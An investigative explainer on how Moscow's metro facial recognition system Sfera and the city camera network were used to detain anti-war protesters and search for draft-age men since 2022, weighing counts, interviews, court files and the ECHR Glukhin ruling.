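# Facial recognition in the Moscow metro and the detention of war opponents and draft-age men since 2022

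## How the metro's facial recognition works and how police used it before 2022

Facial recognition software turns a picture of a face into numbers and scores how similar they are to the numbers stored for other faces. The Moscow metro first tried it in 2018 and has run it across the network since September 2020. For the Reuters article *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with the aid of US tech*, Masri interviewed opponents of the invasion of Ukraine who said police had stopped them in the metro in 2022 after the cameras flagged them. Human Rights Watch (2022) described how the metro's system flagged a protester, whom officers then tried to serve with a draft notice. The mayor's office and the Interior Ministry did not answer Masri's questions, and Russia had expanded the technology without regulation or oversight, as Human Rights Watch had already complained in *Russia* (2021).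 The evidence therefore has to come from detainees, court files, press releases and contracts, which often concern different camera systems.

### From the gate to the officer

A camera photographs passengers as they walk through the metro's gates. The system turns each passenger's face into a biometric code and checks it against police databases, according to the Moscow Department of Transport's *Moscow Metro's video analytics system helped to detect 1032 people* (2021). Moscow's street cameras work in much the same way. *Face Recognition in the City Video Surveillance System*, from the city-backed technology site ICT.Moscow, explains that a detector marks the faces in the frame, and algorithms convert each one into a "unique digital code" and compare it with the codes of wanted people.

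A neural network converts each face into a code, which is a list of numbers. The network is trained on large sets of photographs to produce similar codes for pictures of the same person. The software compares the passenger's code with the code of each face on the watchlist, the set of stored faces that trigger an alert when they appear on camera. It computes a similarity score for each comparison and reports a match if the score is at or above a set value, called the match threshold.

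Facial recognition produces a similarity score, "not a binary yes or no," as the developer Yuri Malkov put it in *How the Russian state uses cameras against protesters* (2022), a study by OVD-Info, an independent Russian group that records political detentions. Police papers from one 2021 case put the similarity between the activist Dmitry Ivanov and a man in protest footage at 77.87%, although the man wore a medical mask. That score came from the city's street system. The metro's system, Sfera, has no published threshold for a match. Ekaterina Abashina, a lawyer with the digital rights group Roskomsvoboda, told OVD-Info that she knew of no precise score that would justify police action.

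A false match is an alert that wrongly identifies a passenger as someone on the watchlist. Some false matches are hard to avoid when crowds are large and watchlists are long. If a million passengers pass the gates and the software compares each of them with 50,000 stored faces, roughly the number in the metro's 2018 trial, it makes 50 billion comparisons. If one in a billion goes wrong (an invented and optimistic rate), police get 50 false alerts. Raising t reduces false alerts but lets more wanted people through. In *Face Recognition with Low False Positive Error Rate*, Bagrov, Konushin and Konushin (2019) rated identifying people across a large city as the hardest task of this kind, because there is no fixed set of people to choose from.

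Sergey Mezhuyev told Roskomsvoboda in October 2020 that police had detained, searched and fingerprinted him in the metro after a false match. He said the system had compared him with a rough composite sketch of a suspect. According to Human Rights Watch, the officers admitted the mistake and warned him that his troubles would continue until they found the right man.

Stops of protesters mostly raise a different problem. If police have put a protester's photograph on the watchlist, a correct match leads them to the protester, and better software makes this more reliable. In the Moscow Department of Transport's *900 suspects detained with the help of Moscow Metro's face recognition system* (2021), Andrei Kichigin, the metro's head of security, said the system checks only wanted people, since for anyone else "there is nothing to compare to". But the gates have to convert every face to find the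 wanted ones, and his assurance does not specify whom the police count as wanted.

Officials say the police get a notice within seconds of a match. An operator may compare the two pictures before officers respond, as is common with such systems, but the department's description doesn't mention this step. Kirill Koroteev, a lawyer with the human rights group Agora, said in Reuters' *'Face control'* (2021) that it was unclear how automated the system was and which databases it used. The people Masri interviewed said officers reached them within seconds or minutes. Sergei Obukhov, a Communist politician whom police detained in the metro in September 2021, told OVD-Info that officers showed him a phone with a video still next to an old photograph of him.

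### The city network, Sfera and Face Pay

Moscow has more than one facial recognition system, though reports often refer to "the facial recognition system". The largest is the city camera network, which covers streets, courtyards and the entrances of apartment buildings. Moscow's Department of Information Technologies runs it and keeps the footage in a central store that police can search. Several companies have supplied its software. Figures for its size vary. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) reports that all of the city's roughly 175,000 cameras had live recognition by September 2020, while ICT.Moscow put the number connected at 105,000 as late as April 2023. The lower figure comes from the city itself and is probably the safer one.

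The city's transport department runs Sfera (also written Sphere or Sphera), the metro's facial recognition system. In September 2020 the deputy mayor for transport, Maxim Liksutov, said metro stations had 5,000 recognition cameras, according to ICT.Moscow's *Moscow subway to deploy facial recognition payment system* (2020). The Moscow Department of Transport wrote in *In July 2021, in Moscow Metro, the Sfera facial recognition system identified* (2021) that the data go to a processing centre that only law enforcement agencies can enter.

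Accounts of when Sfera began differ by more than two years, largely because they date different events. The European Court of Human Rights dates the first recognition cameras in the underground to spring 2018 and mentions live tests in Moscow in 2019. These earlier dates refer to trials. The official start date is September 2020, according to the Moscow Department of Transport. The metro's press service also said that the system "entered full effect" early that month, in TASS's *Over 900 suspects apprehended thanks to facial recognition system in Moscow Metro*.

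Face Pay lets passengers pay the fare by looking into a camera at a special turnstile. It opened at more than 240 stations on 15 October 2021, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Metro Introduces 'World's First' Pay-by-Face System* (2021). To use it, passengers upload a photograph and link it to a bank card and a metro card. Face Pay is voluntary, whereas Sfera scans people who never signed up.

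It is hard to establish how much data passes between the systems. Face Pay and Sfera have a common origin. The Village, a Moscow online magazine, described the payment project as part of the metro's development of video surveillance. That does not show that police search the payment photographs, and they were already picking people out at the gates months before Face Pay opened. The International Press Institute describes Sfera as integrated into the wider city system, which includes the street cameras, but this could mean a shared watchlist, shared footage or something looser. Police at least have access to both systems. A government decree of April 2017, which the European Court of Human Rights summarised, gave the police and the Federal Security Service access to data from the metro's security systems, and Moscow police also have accounts in the city's store of footage.

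### From wanted criminals to protesters, 2017–2021

Moscow used facial recognition at protests almost immediately. According to The Bell's *Moscow is expanding its use of face recognition technology*, the mayor's office tested 1,500 cameras in 2017 and first used them at the protests that the opposition politician Alexei Navalny led on 12 June. In September the city announced a network of 160,000 cameras, all connected to facial recognition according to its notice on mos.ru, *Moscow has one of the world's largest CCTV systems with face recognition*. Masri and the European Court both put the number connected at just over 3,000, which is far more plausible because the city itself claimed only 105,000 six years later.

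The metro trial followed in spring 2018. Police detained 42 people in a month at four stations, a vice president of the state-owned bank Sberbank said in The Moscow Times' *Moscow Arrests 42 Suspects Using New Facial Recognition Technology in Metro Stations* (2018). Sergey Chemezov, head of the state corporation Rostec, later said that about 500 cameras had helped police detain about 180 people during the football World Cup, which Russia hosted that summer. According to OVD-Info, this figure covers several cities and includes street and stadium cameras as well as those in the metro, though it is sometimes cited as a figure for the metro alone.

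Moscow's IT department counted 152 detentions at public events between March 2018 and mid-2019, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Police Detain Hundreds in 2 Years With Facial Recognition* (2019). In August 2019 police also used metro footage in the case of a solo demonstrator, Nikolai Glukhin. Once Sfera was running across the network, officials published totals regularly. The Moscow Department of Transport reported that Sfera helped to find 1,032 people in a little over five months of 2021, including 21 accused of particularly serious crimes. The department did not say whether any of the others were protesters.

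Police began targeting protesters on a large scale in 2021, mostly by identifying them from images of a protest and detaining them days or months later. OVD-Info counted at least 454 such detentions that year, 363 of them over the 21 April rally for Navalny, where Moscow police had largely left the crowd alone at the time. The detainees included at least three journalists who had covered the rally, according to Amnesty International's *Russia* (2021).

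OVD-Info partly inferred the role of facial recognition in each of the 454 detentions. It relied on the scale of the detentions and on what police told some detainees, and it noted that many were not public figures whom officers would recognise. Among the 2021 rulings on protest offences that the group searched, only six mentioned facial recognition or something like it, and in four of those the defence had raised it. Other files contain indirect signs, such as a similarity percentage printed under a photograph. Police could also have found some people through social media, which they were monitoring at the same time.

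Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Moscow court cases and also found that cameras had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters, most of whom police detained in 2021. The 2,000 is the number of cases reviewed, not the number of arrests by facial recognition. Reuters' *Court cases that used Russian surveillance as evidence* reports that several files explicitly mention a recognition algorithm and that others describe comparisons with passport photographs. Appeal courts upheld about 90% of the 153 guilty rulings that were appealed. The review is good evidence that courts accepted camera identifications of protesters, but it provides much less evidence about the metro gates, because in most of the cases that relied on surveillance the footage came from the IT department, meaning the city network.

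Police detained Vladimir Zalishchak, a municipal deputy, at Krylatskoye station on 2 February 2021 over a rally ten days earlier. Their report, which OVD-Info quotes, attributes the detention to a "Face Control" system on a ticket barrier in the station's eastern lobby and describes him as someone under monitoring for breaking the rules on protests. So by early 2021 at least one person was on a metro watchlist for attending a rally.

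Police used facial recognition to keep people away from protests before 2022, although Daria Korolenko, a lawyer with OVD-Info, called this "a new practice" when she spoke to Masri about that year. Georgy Malets, a 30-year-old photographer, had covered the Navalny rally of 23 January 2021 on assignment. Police came to his home about it on 30 January, according to *Georgy Malets*, an entry in Justice for Journalists' log of attacks on media workers. The next day he set out for another rally, and five officers met him at Tverskaya metro station. "They were clearly looking for me," he said in the log's entry for that day, *Georgiy Malets*.

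Malets told Reuters that police told him a "Face-ID" camera system had identified him. They had photographs with them, and he recognised one as his own social media profile picture. They questioned him for four hours as a witness in a criminal case about the earlier rallies, then let him go without charge. By then he had missed the protest. This was in effect preventive detention, since he had committed no new offence.

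Other accounts from the same day also suggest that police used facial recognition to detain people before the rally, though some are weaker evidence than others. Samariddin Radzhabov, who had been tried over a bottle thrown at a policeman in 2019, said police detained him in the metro before the rally and then released him. Police told Mikhail Schulmann's lawyer that "face control" had reacted to Schulmann, the husband of a well-known political scientist. But *Fears raised over facial recognition use at Moscow protests* (Bacchi, 2021) reports that the Schulmanns had walked up to officers to ask about station closures, so a camera may not have been what first drew police attention to him. The strongest evidence comes from an unnamed law enforcement source, who told the state news agency TASS that police had used the cameras to detain regular protesters ahead of the rallies, according to The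 Moscow Times' *Moscow To Expand Metro Facial Recognition Network* (2021). In 2022, people began to protest against the war, and the laws became harsher.

### The law and the call-up in 2022

Vice's *U.S. Hardware Is Fueling Russia's Facial Recognition Crackdown on Anti-War Dissidents* dates Russia's ban on public criticism of the war to 4 March 2022, about a week after the full-scale invasion. The ban covers "public actions aimed at discrediting" the use of the armed forces, and a companion rule covers deliberately false information about them. Masri gives the penalties as fines and prison terms of three to 15 years. Until then, a person who demonstrated alone, without a structure such as a stand, did not have to notify the authorities. The new offence depended on the protester's message, so demonstrating alone no longer offered much protection.

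The rules on the cameras were older and less strict. According to the European Court of Human Rights' summary, Russia's personal data law required written consent for the use of biometric data but made exceptions for transport security and police search operations. The Constitutional Court had ruled in 1998 that such operations must concern crimes, and most protest offences in Russia are administrative. A search for fugitives at the gates therefore fits these exceptions fairly well, and much better than a search for people who might attend a rally.

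President Putin announced a partial mobilization on 21 September 2022, and Moscow's mobilization decree followed the next day. Mobilization calls up reservists, many of whom have already served, to fight in the war. Conscription calls up young men (aged 18 to 27 at the time) each spring and autumn for one year of service. The two have separate legal grounds and notices, although English-language reports tend to use "draft" for both. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Moscow mayor* reports that on 17 October Mayor Sergei Sobyanin declared mobilization in the capital over and said that notices already sent to homes and workplaces were no longer valid. Police who stopped a man in the metro for the army after that date were therefore probably not mobilizing him. Police also did not need cameras to find men during the mobilization. Novaya Gazeta Europe reported raids in which officers handed out notices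 in the street, a practice that the upper house of parliament later called illegal.

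## Counts, interviews and court files on opponents of the war

The best-known source, and the easiest to misread, is OVD-Info's count of at least 141 preventive detentions in 2022. Reuters interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in the metro, and lawsuits have made a few police and court documents public.

### What the 141 detentions cover

Reuters' *Preventive detentions using facial recognition in 2022* breaks OVD-Info's data down by date. Police detained 37 people on 9 May (Victory Day), 43 on 12 June (Russia Day), 41 on 22 August (National Flag Day) and nine on 22 September, the day after Putin announced the mobilization. These account for 130 of the 141 detentions. Reuters also lists 30 September, when Putin signed the annexation of four Ukrainian territories, but gives no number for it, so the other 11 may belong there. OVD-Info's *Wartime repressions report. Eight months of war.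 October 2022* (2022) instead puts all 141 on the three holidays and 30 September, without mentioning 22 September, which would leave 20 for 30 September. The total is the same either way, but the September numbers are less certain than the holiday ones.

OVD-Info published the figure by 25 October 2022, so it does not cover the last two months of the year, and it covers only four or five days of the earlier months. Police also made stops on other days. In one letter, they describe a detention on 23 September after an alert from Sfera. Masri, in *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent*, describes how police detained a man in the metro on 1 September.

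Cases reach OVD-Info mainly because detainees report them. Some call the group's legal hotline from custody, which The Moscow Times mentioned in its story on the Flag Day detentions, and others get in touch afterwards. Someone whom police hold for only ten minutes may never call. Police also left few records. On 30 September, according to OVD-Info, they took written explanations or gave warnings, then let people go without drawing up a record. The count of 141 is therefore a minimum. It also does not cover all uses of Sfera, which was also being used to search for criminal suspects and missing people.

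The count can rise after the event. On the evening of 22 August, OVD-Info knew of 33 detentions in the metro and attributed only some of them to facial recognition. The later figure for that day is 41, all attributed to facial recognition. Detainees may have supplied the missing details, but neither count comes with evidence for each case.

The figure of 141 may be too high in one respect, because Reuters writes of 141 people while OVD-Info counts detentions. Police detained at least one activist on both the morning and the evening of 22 August. They also detained Arina Yaroslavtseva twice on Russia Day, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *OVD-Info*, and they stopped some people on several of the holidays. If OVD-Info counted each stop separately, fewer than 141 people were detained.

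*The stalker state*, which OVD-Info published in August 2023, gives a larger number. It mentions at least 595 cases in which the authorities used facial recognition against dissenters, 141 of them preventive. The other 454 exactly match the number of after-the-fact detentions that OVD-Info recorded in 2021. The group doesn't say that it added the two older counts, but the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. If it did add them, the total includes no new cases after October 2022, and about three quarters of the cases concern protests from before the full-scale invasion. The 595 is therefore not a reliable count of war opponents whom the cameras caught.

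There is no official figure to compare with any of these. The Kremlin referred Masri's questions to the mayor's office, which did not answer them.

### What 29 detainees told Reuters

All but one of the 29 people Masri interviewed said they had understood from officers that facial recognition had flagged them. At least 14 said officials had mentioned Sfera. Police held them for between 10 minutes and 18 hours, at a metro station or a police station, and charged none of them. Seven said police told them outright that the purpose was to stop them protesting. Before their release, at least 12 signed a paper promising not to protest or acknowledging a warning.

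The 29 detainees included students, pensioners, a scientist and a courier. One man was on his way to the theatre with his wife and children, and a woman was taking her mother to the doctor, so police were also picking up people who were not visibly heading for a rally. All 29 were critical of the Kremlin, and most had been to anti-government protests before.

In May 2022 Andrey Chernyshov, a 51-year-old bank employee, stood alone in Pushkin Square with a home-made poster that included the words "Peace to Ukraine". A little over a week later, police stopped him in a metro station on his way to an anti-war protest and told him he was on a wanted list. He said officers at the station's police office told him that the facial recognition system had flagged him because of his activism. They released him without charge after a few hours, but police detained him again on his way home that day. This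 time a man in plain clothes from the Centre for Combating Extremism, a police unit that deals with political cases, questioned him about the war. The man advised Chernyshov to stay away from demonstrations because he had a young child, which Chernyshov said he took as a threat.

Police detained Chernyshov in the metro again in June, in August and on 1 September, when he was on his way to work. He said that in September they kept him handcuffed in a cell overnight and used a stun gun on him when he asked them to loosen the cuffs. They released him the next morning, again without charge. About two weeks later a hooded man sprayed paint in his face, and he then received an anonymous letter with a photograph of the attack. He left for the United States with his family. The Russian authorities did not respond to Masri's questions about him. He gave her photographs of several of his detentions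 and protests, which support his account of the stops but can't show what triggered them.

Alexander Zharov, a civil rights activist, filmed his own detention in August, and Luba Krutenko, an architect, kept a copy of a warning she had signed. But most of the interviews have the same limit, because the link to facial recognition rests on what officers said, and officers may not always have known the reason for a stop. On 30 September some of them admitted to detainees that they didn't understand what had set off the system.

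Krutenko's case also shows why each encounter with police should be examined separately. On 6 May officers were waiting outside her carriage when her train from northern Russia arrived in Moscow. Ticket records could explain this as well as cameras could. An officer had told her by phone in April that police could check the camera at her building's entrance, and such cameras are part of the city network. It was only on 9 May that officers told her a camera at a metro gate had recognised her. At the police station another officer said they had a list of would-be protesters to keep away from the centre that day.

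Masri's interviews with 29 people are enough to establish a pattern of police behaviour, especially since so many of the interviewees separately heard the name of the same system, but they don't show how common it was. She sought out people whom police had stopped, so the interviews can't be used to estimate how many known opponents of the war passed through the gates undisturbed. They can't be used to estimate the rate of false matches either, because the sample was unlikely to include passengers with no interest in politics whom the system had mistaken for activists.

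Her finding that police charged nobody also applies only to her 29 cases. On 22 August police reportedly charged another detainee with discrediting the army over clothes that read "I'm against war".

### Where the photographs came from

Police stopped Pyotr Ivanov, a reporter for the independent outlet SOTA, as he entered the Moscow metro on 12 June on his way home to St Petersburg. He told the International Press Institute that he had no criminal record or unpaid fines and had not taken part in any recent protest. The officers knew only that Sfera had flagged him. They held him for several hours and released him without explaining why.

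SOTA traced the picture to its own Telegram channel. The outlet had posted it to announce the release of Ivanov and a colleague, who had been detained while covering an anti-war demonstration in St Petersburg on 6 March. If SOTA is right, someone took a press photograph of a reporter from the internet and put it on a Moscow watchlist within about three months. The police have not confirmed SOTA's identification of the picture.

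Mikhail Schulmann's case, also from 2021, resembles that of Malets and his profile picture. Sarkis Darbinyan of Roskomsvoboda told the International Press Institute that the photograph used to flag Schulmann came from a 2012 news article about an assault on him.

In its study of the 2021 cases, OVD-Info found that police had compared protest footage with photographs from passports, some of them expired, and from social cards, which the city issues to residents who receive benefits. Police also photograph detainees at stations, often against their will. A security expert told OVD-Info that these pictures could be used for facial recognition, but the group found no documented case of this. Only 16 of the 164 people whose cases it examined said that police had photographed them during an earlier detention, so the pictures used to identify most of them must have come from elsewhere. Most of these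 cases concern the city network, however, and Sfera's list may draw on a different mix of sources.

When an officer stopped the courier Sergei Pinchuk on 9 May, Pinchuk saw about ten photographs of himself on the officer's handheld device, all apparently taken by metro cameras on different dates. These may have been earlier sightings rather than the photograph on the watchlist. If so, the system had been keeping a record of his journeys, possibly for weeks, before police used it to stop him.

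### Sfera in the Moscow courts

By the end of 2022, OVD-Info had helped detainees file 18 lawsuits over preventive detentions. The detainees asked the courts to declare both the use of Sfera and the detentions unlawful. In response to the suits, police had to explain the detentions in writing, which they had rarely done at the stations. OVD-Info published excerpts from these explanations.

The most precise excerpt is from a 1 March 2023 decision of Moscow's Nikulinsky District Court about a man detained at Krasnye Vorota station. An officer reported that at about 19:44 on 30 September 2022, Sfera's operator signalled that a person "resembling" the man was passing through the northern entrance hall. Police detained him on the platform at 19:46. According to the file, he had been under surveillance since 16:59 on 21 September.

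Putin announced the mobilization that day. Most likely, someone added the man to the watchlist that afternoon, when the authorities had reason to expect protests, and left him there. Nine days later, on the day of the annexation ceremony, he walked past a camera. The excerpt doesn't state why he was under surveillance or who ordered it, and it includes no similarity score.

The same court's decision of 23 January 2023 concerns a woman at Novoperedelkino station. Two officers testified that at about 13:00 on 22 August 2022 they received a text message from Sfera's operator saying that a woman on the system's wanted list "for participation in a rally" had entered the station. They asked her to leave the train, took her to the police unit and checked her against a police database. The court also noted that she had been fined 50,000 roubles (about $540) for discrediting the army.

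In both files, a human operator came between the facial recognition match and the officers on the platform. The Novoperedelkino file also helps to show whom police counted as wanted, which by August 2022 included people whose listed offence was going to a rally.

In a letter to another detainee, whom they had taken to a station on 23 September, police wrote that data from Sfera had identified the person as a participant in a public rally. They wrote that their databases then confirmed two cases under the article on protest rules, one from 22 February 2022, two days before the invasion. Officers gave the detainee an oral reprimand and a warning against future offences. The excerpt does not mention a new offence that day or an outstanding penalty.

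The transport department refused to tell the court what legal status people on Sfera's lists have. It argued that the lawsuit's real aim was to obtain, and perhaps disclose, information about the technical tools of the metro's security service. But the department could have explained the legal grounds for putting a person on a list without revealing how the software works.

In every case known to OVD-Info by August 2023, the court of first instance had refused to find the detention unlawful. The group was then still challenging the decisions and planned to turn to United Nations bodies if the Russian courts rejected its arguments.

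### Glukhin v. Russia and the later Strasbourg rulings

Nikolai Glukhin's case had a different outcome at the European Court of Human Rights. On 23 August 2019 he rode the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing prison over repeated protests. The police anti-extremism unit found pictures of the ride on a public Telegram channel, and within two days it had Glukhin's name and address. On 30 August officers went to his home while he was out, and about an hour later police arrested him at a metro station. He said they told him the metro's facial recognition cameras had identified him. A Moscow court fined him 20,000 roubles (about €283) for not giving notice of a solo demonstration with a "quickly (de)assembled object", the cardboard figure.

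In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights inferred that police had used facial recognition to identify Glukhin, although nothing in his file mentioned it. The court's reasoning matters for the 2022 cases because their files have the same gap. Russian law did not require police to record their use of the technology or to give the person access to any record, so the judges did not hold the lack of documents against him. The Telegram pictures contained nothing that would identify him, yet police identified him in under two days and never explained how. The court asked the Russian government about this directly, but it did not answer. It instead cited a decree on metro cameras that detect "target persons", which the court read as an implicit admission. The judges also took note of OVD-Info's study of other cases.

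The inference that police used facial recognition is stronger for Glukhin's identification than for his arrest. Police already knew his address by 30 August and might have found him at a station by other means, such as his phone. The court inferred the use of live cameras from his account of what officers had said and from the government's silence and its reference to the decree. It accepted this only "in the particular circumstances of the case".

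Police told Glukhin that he was on a wanted list, according to *European Court of Human Rights*, a statement by ARTICLE 19, a free-speech group that intervened in the case. But the government told the court that he was on no such list. Both can be true if the cameras were checking faces against a list that had no formal legal status, which would fit the transport department's later refusal to explain Sfera's lists.

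On 4 July 2023 the court unanimously found violations of the rights to private life and to freedom of expression. The judges accepted that police had some basis in Russian law, but the law set no limits on when they could use facial recognition or against whom, and allowed it for any offence, however minor. The court required the highest level of justification for live recognition, and a peaceful demonstration held without notice fell far short of that. It awarded Glukhin €9,800 in damages and €6,400 in costs. The court did not rule out all police use of facial recognition, and said it was deciding only whether the processing of his data was justified.

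Russia stopped corresponding with the European Court of Human Rights in March 2022 and left the European Convention on Human Rights on 16 September that year. It remains bound by judgments on events before that date but, as OVD-Info notes, has refused to carry them out. The court therefore has jurisdiction over the stops on 9 May, 12 June and 22 August 2022, including the one at Novoperedelkino, but not over the stop at Krasnye Vorota, which took place two weeks after Russia left the convention.

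The European Court of Human Rights has since treated *Glukhin* as settled law. It found the same violation in *Perevozchenko and Others v. Russia* (2024), for people whom police had identified as participants in Moscow protests in 2021, and again in *Bogomolov and Others v. Russia* (2025). *Safronov and Others v. Russia* (2024) dealt with 39 applications over anti-war protests in 2022, most of them in Moscow, but the only facial recognition violation the court found concerned a rally in Novosibirsk.

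In these three rulings, each facial recognition violation concerns someone whom police identified as a protester and a court then convicted. Each violation takes up a line or two of a table, and none of the rulings is about a preventive stop in the metro. People whom police stopped in the metro and released without charge had no conviction to appeal, so they first had to sue in Moscow, as the 18 did.

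### How far the evidence agrees

The accounts agree well. The two-minute response at Krasnye Vorota matches the quick responses that Masri's interviewees described. Officers told Krutenko about a list of would-be protesters, and police testified to such a list at Novoperedelkino. Ivanov's case is harder to explain because he had no record of protest offences. His detention in St Petersburg in March may have been enough to put him on the list, or the list may have had no firm criteria.

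The agreement between these sources is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems, because much of the material passed through OVD-Info. The group gave Reuters the count, helped bring the lawsuits, chose which excerpts to publish and wrote the study that the Strasbourg judges took into account. If it was too quick to attribute stops to facial recognition, that mistake could have affected the other sources too.

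The police testimony is the strongest evidence, because officers gave it to defend the stops and had no obvious reason to invent a list of people who had attended rallies. It shows that Sfera led police to known protesters in at least a few cases in August and September 2022. For the rest of the 141, the evidence is mostly detainees' accounts of what officers told them, which is good evidence of a practice but weaker evidence about any single stop. The authorities could probably settle how many stops Sfera prompted, since they were able to tell a court the exact minute when surveillance of one man began.

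## Case reports and official statements on men sought for the army

The evidence that police used the cameras to find men for the army in 2022 is much weaker. It consists of a handful of cases from that autumn, most of them second-hand, and nobody kept a systematic count. OVD-Info wrote in its 2023 report that facial recognition also served the draft effort, but it gave the subject only one sentence and no number.

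### The cases from autumn 2022

The main source is Human Rights Watch's *Russia Uses Facial Recognition to Hunt Down Draft Evaders*, from 26 October 2022. It relays reports by BBC Russian and some Telegram channels that police had detained at least seven men over the previous month, after the city's facial recognition system flagged them as "draft dodgers". Police took the men to a station and then to an enlistment office. Some were released because they were not eligible, but officials told at least two to go to the front. The report doesn't say whether those two went, name any of the seven, or say where police stopped them. Since it refers to the city's system, some of the stops may have been outside the metro.

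Human Rights Watch adds two cases that Roskomsvoboda documented. In one, police detained the activist Yulia Zhivtsova in the metro after the system wrongly flagged her as a draftee. They let her go but charged her with discrediting the army over a "no to war" tattoo on her palm. Zhivtsova said the system had used a photograph police took after detaining her at an anti-war protest. If she is right, the software matched her face correctly and the mistake was in her label on the watchlist, so a better algorithm would not have helped. Police would also have reused a photograph from an earlier detention, a practice OVD-Info had found no case of in its study of 2021.

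Police also detained the science journalist Asya Kazantseva, another former protester, at Pionerskaya station in late September. According to Meduza's *Pregnant journalist in Moscow arrested for 'referendums'* (2022), police first told Kazantseva, who was in late pregnancy, that they were detaining her "as a conscript", then said it was "because of the referendums", the votes Russia had just held in occupied parts of Ukraine. Police had also stopped her on Russia Day in June, when they made her write that people with past administrative arrests should keep out of the metro on the holiday. A list of protesters therefore seems more likely to have triggered her detention than a list of draftees.

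Officers may not have known why an alert came up. Yekaterina Maksimova, a journalist and activist whom police detained five times in a year, said in The Star's *The cyber gulag* that officers would tell her the cameras had "reacted" to her but often seemed not to understand why.

In Roskomsvoboda's other case, the metro's system flagged a protester, given the pseudonym "Andrey", and police then tried to serve him with a draft notice. Viktor Kapitonov, a 27-year-old activist who had protested regularly since 2013, said in a February 2023 interview that two officers had stopped him near the turnstiles at Avtozavodskaya station, just after Putin announced the mobilization, because facial recognition had flagged him. He ended up at a recruitment office, where about 15 people were waiting, but the staff let him skip the queue. They wanted to force him to enlist, and he avoided it by explaining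 that he had a disability.

Some of these cases may overlap. Human Rights Watch counts Zhivtsova separately from the seven men, but Andrey and Kapitonov could both be among the seven, and could even be the same person. The cases therefore involve at least seven men, and perhaps nine.

It is also unclear which list flagged them. Enlistment officials may have given police the names of men who had ignored their notices. Or police may have used their existing list to catch protesters, and then sent the men among them to the army. Human Rights Watch raised this second possibility, and noted that police across Russia were handing notices to people detained at protests against the mobilization. OVD-Info counted nine preventive detentions on 22 September alone, which shows that police were using the list of protesters at the time.

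The second explanation fits Andrey and Kapitonov better, because both had protested. The phrase "draft dodgers" supports the first explanation for the seven, but only weakly, because officers also called a pregnant woman a conscript.

### Document checks outside the stations

In October 2022, officials stopped many men for the draft at metro stations without using cameras to find them. On 14 October, officials in Moscow and St Petersburg checked the papers of passers-by around station entrances, according to The Moscow Times' *Outrage as Russian Military Recruiters Resort to Rounding Up Conscripts* (2022). Meduza's *Moscow men ambushed and drafted near subway stations* lists seven Moscow stations where police appear in photos and videos published by the Telegram channel Ostorozhno, Novosti. In one video, the person filming says that police are stopping "all the younger guys". A man whom a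 draft brigade detained near Shchelkovskaya station complained that its members were "grabbing everyone" and demanding written proof of exemption.

Police and draft officials also looked for men in places without gates. Mediazona's *Partial social mobility* (2022) describes how they rounded up men at hostels, offices, rehearsal studios and centres for the homeless in the fourth week of the mobilization.

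Maxim Loktev, Moscow's military commissar, or chief enlistment officer, denied that anyone was handing out draft notices at metro stations. He told journalists that the "ambushes" were ordinary police work to catch criminals and had nothing to do with mobilization, but acknowledged that this work also covered draft dodgers. His statements don't establish whether police used facial recognition to find them.

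A report that police stopped a man "at the metro" and took him to an enlistment office therefore does not establish that facial recognition was used. It helps to know whether officers let other men pass and whether they knew his name before they saw his passport. Human Rights Watch gives neither detail for the seven.

### Would there have been too many false matches?

Former employees of NtechLab, which supplied facial recognition software to the city, doubted in early 2023 that police could use it to catch draft dodgers, because it would produce too many false matches. The number of false alerts per day is about passengers × faces on the watchlist × false-match rate per comparison. The real values are not public, so all the figures here are assumptions. With 6 million passengers a day and a false-match rate of one in a billion, a watchlist of 1,000 activists would produce 6 false alerts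 a day, and a watchlist of 100,000 men would produce 600. At a rate of one in ten million, the longer list would produce 60,000 false alerts a day, which would clearly justify the former employees' doubts.

But the police care about how many false alerts they get for each correct one. Suppose 5% of the people on a list take the metro on a given day and the software recognises 80% of those who do. The list of 100,000 then produces 4,000 correct alerts and 600 false ones, while the list of 1,000 produces 40 correct alerts and six false ones. In both cases, about 13% of the alerts are false. A longer list means more work, but it doesn't by itself make each alert less reliable.

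This assumes that the people on both lists ride equally often and that their photographs are equally good. Men on a draft list might ride less, since those avoiding the army have a reason to stay out of the metro, and their photographs might be worse, since they might come from old passports. Young men would also be easier to confuse with other passengers, because so many passengers are young men.

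If a higher match threshold cut the false-match rate to a tenth, the 600 false alerts would fall to 60, but the system would miss more of the men being sought. Such misses are serious when police are looking for a murderer, but matter less to an enlistment office, which can fill its quota with other men.

A human check would also reduce mistaken stops. Court files on protesters show that an operator passed the alerts to officers, but not how carefully anyone had compared the pictures. At 30 seconds each, checking all 4,600 alerts would take about 38 hours, or one working day for about five people. If the operators rejected nine in ten of the false matches, officers would stop about 60 people a day by mistake.

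A passport check is the last safeguard against a false match. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Facial Recognition System to Track Ukrainians Wanted for Arrest* reports that police in St Petersburg detained the singer Dmitry Galyaminsky in April 2026 after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to the Ukrainian journalist Dmytro Gordon, and that his documents cleared up the mistake. A passport check might not free a man wrongly matched to a draftee, because he could be liable for service himself.

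The former employees' objection therefore depends heavily on the false-match rate and is weak evidence of whether police tried. Searching for every man liable for mobilization might have been very wasteful, but in October 2022 officers were already stopping men without any match. Searching for a few thousand men who had ignored their notices would have been manageable on most of these assumptions.

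The quality of the watchlist may have been a bigger problem than the facial recognition software. Novaya Gazeta Europe reported that Oleg Vasilyev, a Muscovite with spinal muscular atrophy, received a mobilization notice. If a man like him were put on a watchlist, even a correct match would lead police to someone who could not serve.

### Conscripts since 2023

Officials have been more open about conscription. In April 2023 Loktev told TASS that Moscow was using its video surveillance systems to find out where conscripts live. He said many didn't report because they had moved from their registered address and so never received a summons by hand. Meduza's *Moscow chief draft officer says authorities using facial recognition cameras* (2023) quotes him as adding that employers, on the mayor's instructions, were giving the commissariat information, and that universities were helping too.

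Meduza and The Jerusalem Post quote Loktev as mentioning video surveillance but not facial recognition. The news reports themselves describe the cameras as using facial recognition. They are probably right, since it's hard to see how else cameras could find one man's home in a city the size of Moscow. According to RFE/RL (2026), police can upload a photograph and reconstruct a person's movements. Searching the city camera network for an address this way doesn't require an alert at a metro gate. Kyiv Post confused the system with the one that passengers use to pay their fares.

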